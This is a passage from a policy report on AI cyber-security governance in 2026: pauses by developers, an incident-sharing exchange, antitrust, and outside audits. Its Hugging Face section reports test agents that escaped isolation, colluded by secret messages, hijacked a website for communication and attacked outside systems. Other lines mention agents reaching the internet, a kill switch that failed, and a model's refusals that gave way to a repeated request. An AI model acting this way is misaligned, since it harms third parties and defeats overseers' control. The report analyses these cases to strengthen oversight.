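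The trade group should therefore use the growth rate to decide how often to review its baseline, and staged attacks to decide what to change. Demanding 5.9 times as much protection every year would be a mistake, even if anyone knew how to measure that.

### How soon others get the same skill

The most capable models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can block attacks and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of these models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

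The lower figure comes from AISI's short tasks, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again.

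Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model was released on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. If the gap stays the same, an equally skilled open model would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI says the gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of spring 2026. But if a group reviews its baseline yearly, both releases could easily happen between two reviews.

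### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights.

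On 18 August a significant number of these jobs were still waiting to move to environments that met the requirements, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's two-week training pause was a separate response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. On 28 August the company restarted a large training run it had held back for longer. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

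The confirmation needed new tests because Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement benchmark built from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

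An incident, rather than a capability threshold, prompted Anthropic's pause. On 23 July it started searching its past test runs, found signs that models had reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. AISI later did much the same after its agents acted against real people during one of its tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

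| Pause | What triggered it | How fast | Who decided | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Signs of internet access in past runs | Same day | Anthropic | New monitoring and isolation, and new practices for outside testers; running again by 31 August |
| OpenAI's work with Astra | Tests and expert opinion that couldn't rule out Critical | Announced within a day | OpenAI | Each job has to meet the new requirements |
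| AISI's riskiest cyber evaluations | An incident in its own testing | In response to the incident | AISI | Limits on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests; most resumed around 1 October |

"Cannot rule out" is a good threshold because it let OpenAI act 25 days before the company was sure. OpenAI's response is harder to assess. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development at Critical until it had a security standard for that level, but in August it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Those requirements were arguably the missing standard. If so, OpenAI wrote the standard, judged its own work against it and released the model, all within four weeks.

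All three organisations acted quickly, but each decided for itself, and no shared standard required a competitor to do the same. Whoever is responsible for a pause may also be under pressure to explain the evidence away. OpenAI's rule for its own monitoring sensibly addresses this by making a pause the default when there is doubt. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

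### Whether AI favours attack or defence

How much a baseline has to change depends partly on which side gains more from AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues from a simple model that attackers have the advantage for now. An attacker has to get past every layer of defence on a path, but needs only one path that works. If layer $k$ on a path fails with probability $b_k$, and everything is independent, the chance of a breach is

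$$1 - \prod_{\text{paths}} \Bigl(1 - \prod_{\text{layers}} b_k\Bigr)$$

With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, an attack along one path succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5%.

The formula also gives an idea of which changes to a baseline are worth most. If better AI doubles each layer's failure rate to 20%, the chance of a breach rises from 9.5% to 55%. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality to every path lowers it to 15%. Removing 90 of the 100 paths instead lowers it to 8%. The Alliance likewise recommends removing paths, for instance by dividing up a network, ahead of strengthening the layers on those that remain.

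The Alliance acknowledges that nobody can measure these variables directly, and that they probably can't be measured cleanly even in principle. Its numbers are illustrative, and real paths aren't independent, since one stolen password can open many of them. The model therefore can't show that attackers are ahead, but it does explain why they would be ahead in a company with many poorly defended paths, and why the defender would be ahead in a company with few such paths.

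The speed of fixes matters too. In the Alliance's illustration, attackers use a new flaw within one to seven days, while a company needs about 60 days to install the fix in a data centre. AI can find flaws for the defender, but a manager still has to agree to take an old system offline. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC added that the result doesn't prove that AI can break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

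The argument that defenders have a temporary advantage depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. If developers give their best models to defenders first, defenders have some months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use an equally good model without safeguards. AISI calls this preparation time. The National Academies also think controlled access can give defenders time, but doubt that it will last, because the technology spreads so quickly.

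Defenders benefit from the advantage only to the extent that they use it. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will also block some legitimate defensive work. Government restrictions can have the same effect. Dozens of security leaders warned in June that the Trump administration's measures against Anthropic could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A thief who copied a closed model's weights could also suddenly end the advantage, which gives developers another reason to protect the weights.

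On balance, the evidence suggests that attackers have a near-term advantage over organisations that are slow to fix known weaknesses. The evidence is much less clear for a developer that controls its own code, can install a fix in a day and has its best models before anyone else.

### A sample trigger clause

The invented trade group could add this clause to its baseline:

1. This clause applies when an independent tester reports that an AI model has copied a protected file in at least three of ten attempts on a test network with every control in the current baseline. The model runs without its safeguards, and each attempt costs at most $1,000.
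2. The group's security secretary owns the response. Within two days of the report, the secretary tells all members which controls the model got past.
3. Within 30 days of the report, a panel chaired by the secretary adopts an interim control or publishes its reasons for changing nothing. If it does neither, the control that the tester recommends takes effect.
4. Members put the interim control into effect within 90 days of the report. A member that misses this deadline may not claim to meet the baseline until it has done so.
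5. The interim control expires after 12 months unless a new test shows that it still makes a difference.

The threshold of three in ten is a compromise. A model whose true success rate is 10% would trigger the clause by chance about 7% of the time, while one with a true rate of 50% would trigger it about 95% of the time. Like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the third item makes action the default. Otherwise, members who dislike the cost could delay action by prolonging the panel's discussions.

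The Zero Energy dates show that the clause can bring in a control too late, because its deadlines run from the test report rather than the model's release. If that range had matched the group's baseline and its goal had been a protected file, the report of 1 December would have led to a decision by 31 December and a new control by 1 March 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so members would have had the control almost six months after the release, when an open model of similar skill might already exist. If the test report had come out on the day of release, the control would have been due by 2 December, a month before the earliest date that AISI's estimate implies. The group should therefore require its members to have each new model tested before they release it.

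The group will also need a steady supply of new tests, because once one model has solved a cyber range, later models will probably solve it too. AISI took five months to build a range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved on its first attempt. A solved range is still useful if the tester keeps recording the time and cost of solving it. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61% from one Astra model to the next, so the group could add a second threshold for a large fall in cost.

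False alarms are cheap by comparison. If the panel suspected that the misconfigured router explained the result, it could have the tester fix the router and run ten more attempts, for about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

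## Agreeing common rules and sharing incidents across the industry

The sample trigger clause depends on the trade group's members already agreeing on who belongs, what counts as a protected file and whose test reports they will accept. Companies can easily differ on all of this. Two members could both report no security incidents this quarter and mean different things, because one counts only break-ins by outsiders while the other also counts its own agents leaving their test environments.

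The number of incidents reported can vary enormously depending on how "incident" is defined. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Fladgate, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Both figures could be right, because the larger one includes any case in which an agent went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable, even if it never reached an outside system.

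### What members have to agree on

A baseline becomes common only when its members have settled at least six things. The answers here are for the invented trade group.

| To settle | The group's answer |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model weights, test environments and agents sold to customers |
| Definitions | An incident is any access that the member didn't authorise, by a person or a model; a near miss is an attempt that a control stopped |
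| Test methods | Outside testers attack every member with the same budget and score the results by the same rules |
| Reporting duties | Members tell anyone affected within 24 hours and the group's security secretary within 72 |
| Membership | Any company whose model passes a stated score on a common hacking test |
| Consequences | A member that breaks a rule may not claim to meet the baseline until it has put the matter right |

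Membership and consequences are hard to settle together, because a company that dislikes the penalty can leave. How much that matters depends on who stands behind the rules. RAND has outlined four models for AI security compliance:

- a government enforces standards for high-risk developers
- a government authorises developers to sell to federal agencies
- an industry consortium certifies companies that comply
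- companies regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence and expertise

A company can avoid the first only by leaving the country's market. It loses federal customers if it doesn't comply with the second. If it doesn't comply with the third, it loses a certificate, which hurts only if customers ask for one. It loses very little by ignoring the fourth. The industry's existing arrangements mostly resemble the fourth.

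### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The Frontier Model Forum mainly publishes descriptions of what its members do. For example, its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers the procedures companies use to find out whether a model could help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. It gives a snapshot of emerging practice across the field, not any one company's method. A new developer can learn a lot from such a document, but an outsider can't use it to show that a member has fallen short. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on AI for cyber defence is similar, and sets out ways defenders could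 use frontier models.

In 2025 the members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This may be the Frontier Model Forum's most useful work, but the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many there have been or what anyone fixed as a result. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its testimony to policymakers, the Forum called for stronger information-sharing channels between companies and government.

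### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. TechCentral reports that developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days ahead. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the board.

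Hassabis modelled his idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the US brokers that fund it. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Reports differ on whether this body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, already exists. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, describes a planned body that the three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

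The plan has also lost federal oversight since July. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies first wanted this oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they now intend to go ahead without it. The Authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

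FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious threat because US law requires most brokers to belong. A federal agency also supervises FINRA's rules. The planned Authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, so a developer that failed a test could resign and release its model anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, which would have avoided this problem.

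### Appia and the UK programme

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, has a narrower job. OpenAI, one of Appia's founders, says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for assessors. These criteria could settle disagreements like the one between the two auditors of the invoice agent, for instance by letting an agent keep a tool only if it uses the tool in a stated share of its jobs.

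Appia also plans to make its specifications modular, so that evidence about a model could be reused when another company builds an application on it. All of this work is still to come, and its value will depend on whether Appia specifies numbers or leaves companies to choose their own.

On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced a programme on best practice. It wants to work out the most urgently needed practices with developers, and these could later feed into formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, particularly because risks now arise during development, before a model is released. The institute draws on three years of testing models, partly alongside its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence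 (apparently the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation).

The institute knows more about attacks on hardened networks than most standards bodies do, and it doesn't sell a model. But it says it isn't seeking to mandate anything, and its access to models depends on developers' goodwill. According to Fladgate, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, a first for a major model.

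### The open letter on cyber defence

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has a list of tasks for each of four groups:

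- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security companies should test defences continuously and help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes.
- Governments should fund essential services that can't afford to act, and widen access to defensive AI.
- Frontier developers should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support.

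The letter is better understood as a set of requests, some of which the signatories address to themselves. Several frontier developers signed it, but the last item commits them to no sums, dates or named recipients, so a signatory could do nothing for a year without breaking its word.

Under the letter's second item, security companies are to judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. This is the most useful part of the letter for measurement, because these are close to outcome measures. If the signatories published all three every quarter, outsiders could tell whether the letter had changed anything.

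Meta, Nvidia and xAI weren't on OpenAI's list of signatories on the day of publication. They may have signed later, and a missing name doesn't prove that a company disagrees.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published a week after the letter, OpenAI set its own contribution at $1 billion, covering subsidised access to its cyber models and products, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. The Brazilian report *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (Exame, 2026) adds that the offer runs for six months and consists of access, not cash. If OpenAI values that access at its list price, the commitment costs it much less than $1 billion.

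Exame also gives results from Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source maintainers. By 25 October, the two companies had 1,995 findings in 68 projects and had written 679 fixes, of which maintainers had accepted 466. The accepted fixes equal 23% of the findings, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's Glasswing ledger. The two projects count different things, but the difference suggests that maintainers are more likely to repair a flaw if the report includes a tested fix. Trail of Bits also checked more than 130 accepted changes and found that 21 had broken something else, though it says none had weakened a security protection.

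### OpenAI's blueprint

On 21 October OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for governments. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, companies that host models, companies that build applications on them, and users. It also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions.

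OpenAI's commitments in the introduction are much less demanding. The company promises to support broad calls for action, work with governments and publish further proposals on the pace of AI development. Its more specific promises are about its own systems and appear in other documents, such as its November statement that frontier training should have no live internet access.

In September, OpenAI urged Congress to make testing standards, independent assessments, security protections and incident reporting mandatory for the most advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The request is meaningful because OpenAI would have to follow the rules too, but it commits the company to nothing unless Congress acts. OpenAI could already report incidents to the standard it proposes.

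### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

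METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until four days later, on 20 July, that agents from its own tests were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August.

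At least two things failed: the isolation was too weak for these models, and OpenAI didn't notice in time that the agents were acting outside it. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, concedes that the company underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. A test environment that is safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor, so evidence about isolation has to expire whenever a stronger model arrives.

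Several measures could have revealed the weakness sooner:

| Measure | What it could have shown |
|---|---|
| Success rate of the strongest available model when it tries to leave the test environment | That the isolation would not hold, before the real tests began |
| Connections to the internet from machines that should be offline (target: 0) | That some runs were already reaching outside |
| Messages between agents that should be isolated from one another (target: 0) | That agents were cooperating |
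| Share of runs that a live monitor can stop | How many runs nobody could interrupt |
| Time to stop every agent in an unannounced drill | Whether staff could end an attack quickly |

The message count might have given months of warning. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI's agents used more than ten websites for unsanctioned communication earlier in the year, and in the spring they turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents. A company that treated the first such message as an incident would have had a reason to stop and check its isolation well before July.

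The drill matters because a safeguard can fail when staff need it. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to the first measure. It reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its strongest models now continuously attack the isolation of its research systems. It also monitors all internal use of models that can operate tools, because it no longer thinks isolation alone is enough. OpenAI would help other developers more if it published how often those attacks succeed.

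The incident also shows how disclosure can help other companies. Anthropic began looking for intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI's announcement, and one of the four it found dated from January. If Anthropic had detected that case at the time and warned its competitors, OpenAI would have had about six months to check its own environments.

### How an incident exchange would work

On 4 August, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, proposed a permanent channel for such warnings, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE is still a draft, and the group has asked others to help write the rules, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports.

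Suppose that during a test, one of the invented developer's agents tries repeatedly to reach a server outside its environment, and a firewall blocks every attempt. This is a near miss. No outsider would ever hear of it, and the developer's own staff might just close the alert. Under the draft, the case could go through these steps:

1. The developer reports the near miss in confidence. If the agent had reached someone else's server, the developer would also have to notify the owner promptly.
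2. Reviewers look at everything that contributed, including the model, its tools, the monitoring, the staff's decisions and any supplier's software. They want to learn from the case and don't assign blame.
3. They write guidance that other members can apply and verify.
4. Where appropriate, SAFE publishes a reusable test or a detection rule without naming the developer.
5. Other members run the test on their own systems and find out whether they have the same weakness.

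The system for publishing flaws in ordinary software fits AI agents badly. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is often no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable.

A simple calculation supports him. Let $N$ members each meet a certain kind of near miss $\lambda$ times a year on average, and let them notice and report a share $q$ of the cases. If cases arise independently, the average wait for the first report, in years, is

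$$\frac{1}{N\lambda q}$$

A company that encounters the problem once every two years ($\lambda = 0.5$) and relies only on its own experience waits two years on average for its first warning, even if it notices every case. Ten such companies that report every case to each other get their first warning after about ten weeks on average. If they report only 30% of cases, they wait eight months. The benefit of sharing therefore depends as much on the share of cases that members detect and report as on the number of members.

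As with a common attack benchmark, SAFE would need to keep some variants of each test secret and replace them regularly.

### Fifty years of aviation reports

US aviation has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines.

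The FAA, the aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, then took over the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, and look for patterns that need a warning. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they are reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

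Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. This is strong evidence that people will report mistakes when it is safe to do so, but much weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airliners also got better warning systems and crews got better training. NASA cautions that the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

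SAFE resembles this scheme in its confidentiality, its interest in near misses and its plan for independent governance, under which no single vendor could control the findings. It lacks the waiver of penalties, which only a regulator or a legislature can grant. Anonymity is also harder for SAFE to protect. Thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, but a report of a cyber test with about 1,200 agents would have pointed to one of very few companies. SAFE's reviewers could wait to combine similar cases before publishing, but that would delay the warning to members.

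SAFE membership should extend well beyond frontier developers. Hundreds of companies run agents, and their near misses would be more numerous and easier to anonymize.

### Antitrust

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and companies sometimes cite it as a reason not to cooperate on safety. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for US antitrust law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", Fladgate reports.

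Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a few companies would get both a rule that is costly for newcomers and permission to discuss it among themselves. But the legal risk depends heavily on what they agree to.

Sharing the details of an attack carries little antitrust risk, since it doesn't affect prices or what anyone sells. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department took the same view of properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information. A common list of controls is riskier if members use it to shut out a rival. An agreement to hold back products is the riskiest, because it limits what customers can buy.

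A November proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to fall into the riskiest group. He wants developers to promise not to go beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, according to a Kyrgyz report, 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which every laboratory could track. Whatever its merits for safety, this would be an agreement among competitors to limit their products, and developers would be unwise to sign it without a waiver or a law.

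Most of what a security baseline needs carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause. The hypothetical trade group can let outside testers decide when its trigger clause applies, keep prices and release dates out of its meetings, and leave each member free to sell a model that doesn't meet the baseline. Fladgate also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. So the lack of an antitrust waiver is a good reason for companies not to agree on a joint pause, but it doesn't justify keeping an attack secret.

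### Newcomers and open models

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect.

The cost of compliance gives his complaint some weight. If a baseline costs $20 million a year regardless of a company's size, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 40%. Helping to write the rules is expensive too. OpenAI lists eight standards groups it takes part in besides Appia, including the Coalition for Secure AI, and few start-ups could send someone to all nine.

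Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, but an exemption based on size leaves a gap, because a small company can also fine-tune a powerful model or have valuable weights stolen. It would be better to base the duties on what a model can do and reduce the cost for small members, for instance by having the trade group pay for their tests.

A baseline can also exclude developers that publish their weights. Requiring a limit on data leaving the weight servers would keep out every open-model developer without making anyone safer, because anyone can download their weights anyway. These developers still have to keep attackers from tampering with the model before release, isolate their tests and notify people whom their agents harm. The invented group could put these duties in a core that applies to everyone, and put protections against weight theft in a module for developers that keep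 their weights secret.

The existing proposals try to include open models. SAFE's procedures are meant to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and Hassabis wants open-source representatives on his proposed board. He also wants to test every frontier model, whatever country it comes from, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how a US-based body would compel Chinese developers to take part. Some of those developers reject the premise, including Zhipu AI founder Tang Jie, who argues that security comes from broad access to technology rather than barriers around it.

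If Chinese developers don't join, a common security baseline can still protect members' model weights and help them warn each other faster, but it can't control how soon attackers get an open model with similar capabilities.

### Silence for fear of liability

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that AI companies have an incentive to limit liability and bad publicity, which isn't the same as an incentive to protect the public. According to The Business Times, OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the story came out that agents had taken over the German website. They may have been waiting for an investigation to finish, but the website's owner and other developers had an interest in hearing straight away.

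Members of SAFE can promise to keep what they hear confidential, but a court could still demand the documents, and the proposal leaves existing legal duties in place. A law could protect the incident report itself while still letting people use the same facts if they find them another way. Aviation works roughly like this, since the FAA doesn't use a pilot's report to punish the pilot but can act on evidence from elsewhere. Under such a law, a hospital harmed by a stolen model could still use its own logs to sue the developer.

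Too much protection would also do damage, because if a report excused everything in it, a careless company could report each failure and carry on as before. The trade group could require members to report any access to someone else's systems, without promising leniency, and let them report near misses voluntarily. A near miss reported within ten days would never count against a member's claim to meet the baseline.

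A member that hid an incident would lose that claim for a year. But the other members can't search its logs, and the penalty deters concealment only if the member thinks it might be caught.

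## Checking companies from outside

An outsider could search a member company's logs, but only if the company or the law allows it. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. An "independent check" can mean anything from a consultant reading the company's policies to a team attacking its servers, and these provide very different evidence.

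### Five kinds of check

Suppose the connection that bypasses the invented developer's limiter was open for 30 days in a 180-day period, and nobody at the company noticed.

An attestation is a signed statement by the company itself. The head of infrastructure could have stated in good faith that all outgoing data passed through the limiter, and nobody would have checked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has chapters on security risk management and on input from external experts, but it is the company's own account. Attestations are useful mainly because they give a court or a customer a definite statement to hold the company to.

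For a management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor checks whether the company regularly assesses its risks and corrects faults. The auditor would have asked for the last internal audit and for proof that staff had acted on it, and would probably have heard about the connection only if the internal auditor had already found it.

Other auditors examine the controls themselves, either on one day or over a period. SOC 2, a common security report in the United States, comes in both versions. An auditor who visited on one random day would have had a 17% chance of being there while the connection was open. An auditor who checked the network's logs for five random days would have had about a 60% chance of including a day when it was open, and one who checked 25 days, about a 99% chance. Either way, the auditor has to find the connections independently, because the company's network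 diagram may leave out the one that matters.

Outside attackers could have used the connection only during those 30 days, and only if they had looked for another way out. If they had found it, they would have shown how serious the fault was, because with no limiter they could have copied the whole dummy file in under half an hour.

The same checks would have had mixed success with the developer's other faults:

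| Check | What it can establish | Would probably have found | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A named executive vouches for a claim | Nothing that the staff didn't already know | The 40 forgotten machines |
| Management-system certificate | The company runs the cycle within a stated scope | An internal audit that nobody followed up | A log that leaves out which files an agent opened |
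| Audit that controls exist | A control was in place on the day | Machines that allow unsigned code, if the auditor scans for them | A faulty connection that staff closed before the visit |
| Audit over a period | Staff applied a control repeatedly | Access approvals without the right signatures | A control that works as designed but doesn't stop an attacker |
| Attack test | What certain attackers achieved under certain rules | A way round the filter on the invoice agent | Weaknesses that the attackers had no time to try |

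A company that can do only one of these checks learns the most from the attack test. That test can show that the limiter failed, but someone has to read the logs to find out how long it had been failing.

### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors rarely look at everything. Suppose the developer's managers approved 6,000 requests for access to its systems last year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds the right signatures on all of them. Samples of this size are common, but they support only a weak conclusion. As with the 300 harmless invoices, the upper limit is the fault rate $p$ at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

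$$(1 - p)^{25} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.11$$

The auditor can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is no higher than about 11%, so almost 700 of the 6,000 approvals could still be faulty. If 60 approvals (1%) are faulty, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains none of them. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, the auditor would need a sample of about 300 with no faults.

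If one of the 25 is faulty, the best estimate of the fault rate is 4%, but the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The auditor should find out how the fault arose before recording it as an isolated exception.

A thief may need only one bad approval, so examining every high-risk approval is better than enlarging the random sample. If 50 of the 6,000 approvals gave access to the weights, the auditor can examine all 50 and sample the rest. Software can also check all 6,000 against the list of current staff.

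The auditor should start from the log of who used the weight servers and ask for the approval behind each entry. Checking the file of approvals, even all of it, would miss an engineer who got access without one. The auditor should also choose the cases themselves and ask for the documents the same day, since a week's notice gives staff time to add a missing signature.

### Lessons from other industries

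*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, examines how the United States gets whole industries to follow security standards. It lists eight regimes, although the number given in the text is seven. They cover nuclear power, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two groups of government contractors. The researchers also held 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which controls developers find hard and how government could help.

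They conclude that a regime needs four elements. Their cases include a failure of each:

| Element | What it involves | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, money and expertise | The US health department's investigators of data breaches fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose |
| Requirements | Clear standards for protecting systems, data and buildings | The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade |
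| Verification | Audits, inspections, reports and scans | Some scanners for payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or loss of a benefit such as a government contract | Some electricity companies didn't fully follow voluntary standards, and the industry body could penalise them only after a 2005 law |

A regime that looks successful can also lapse. The legal authority for the chemical regime expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce it.

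Cloud services may be the most relevant case for AI. The government took so long to approve new providers that some agencies used uncertified services instead. AI developers can release a new model within months of the last one, so if an audit takes longer than that, they will be tempted to release first and finish the audit later.

Mitch and colleagues found no single best design for standards. Industry-led standards may be more lenient, and those for the electric grid omitted some recommended cybersecurity practices. Government standards can become outdated, as those for chemical plants did. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation, while rules that specify only the outcome give companies more freedom in how to achieve it.

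For AI, they rate government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. Under the standards they describe, the government would run its own penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts), inspect sites, require quarterly risk reports and protect whistleblowers. They rate an industry certificate medium-low on both security and compliance.

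These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which approach protects best, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts declined to take part during the change of administration. The study is therefore good evidence of how compliance regimes fail, but weaker evidence that compliance prevents break-ins.

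### The law on security

The main laws on frontier AI rely heavily on what companies write about their own security. This table separates the laws in force from those still to come:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
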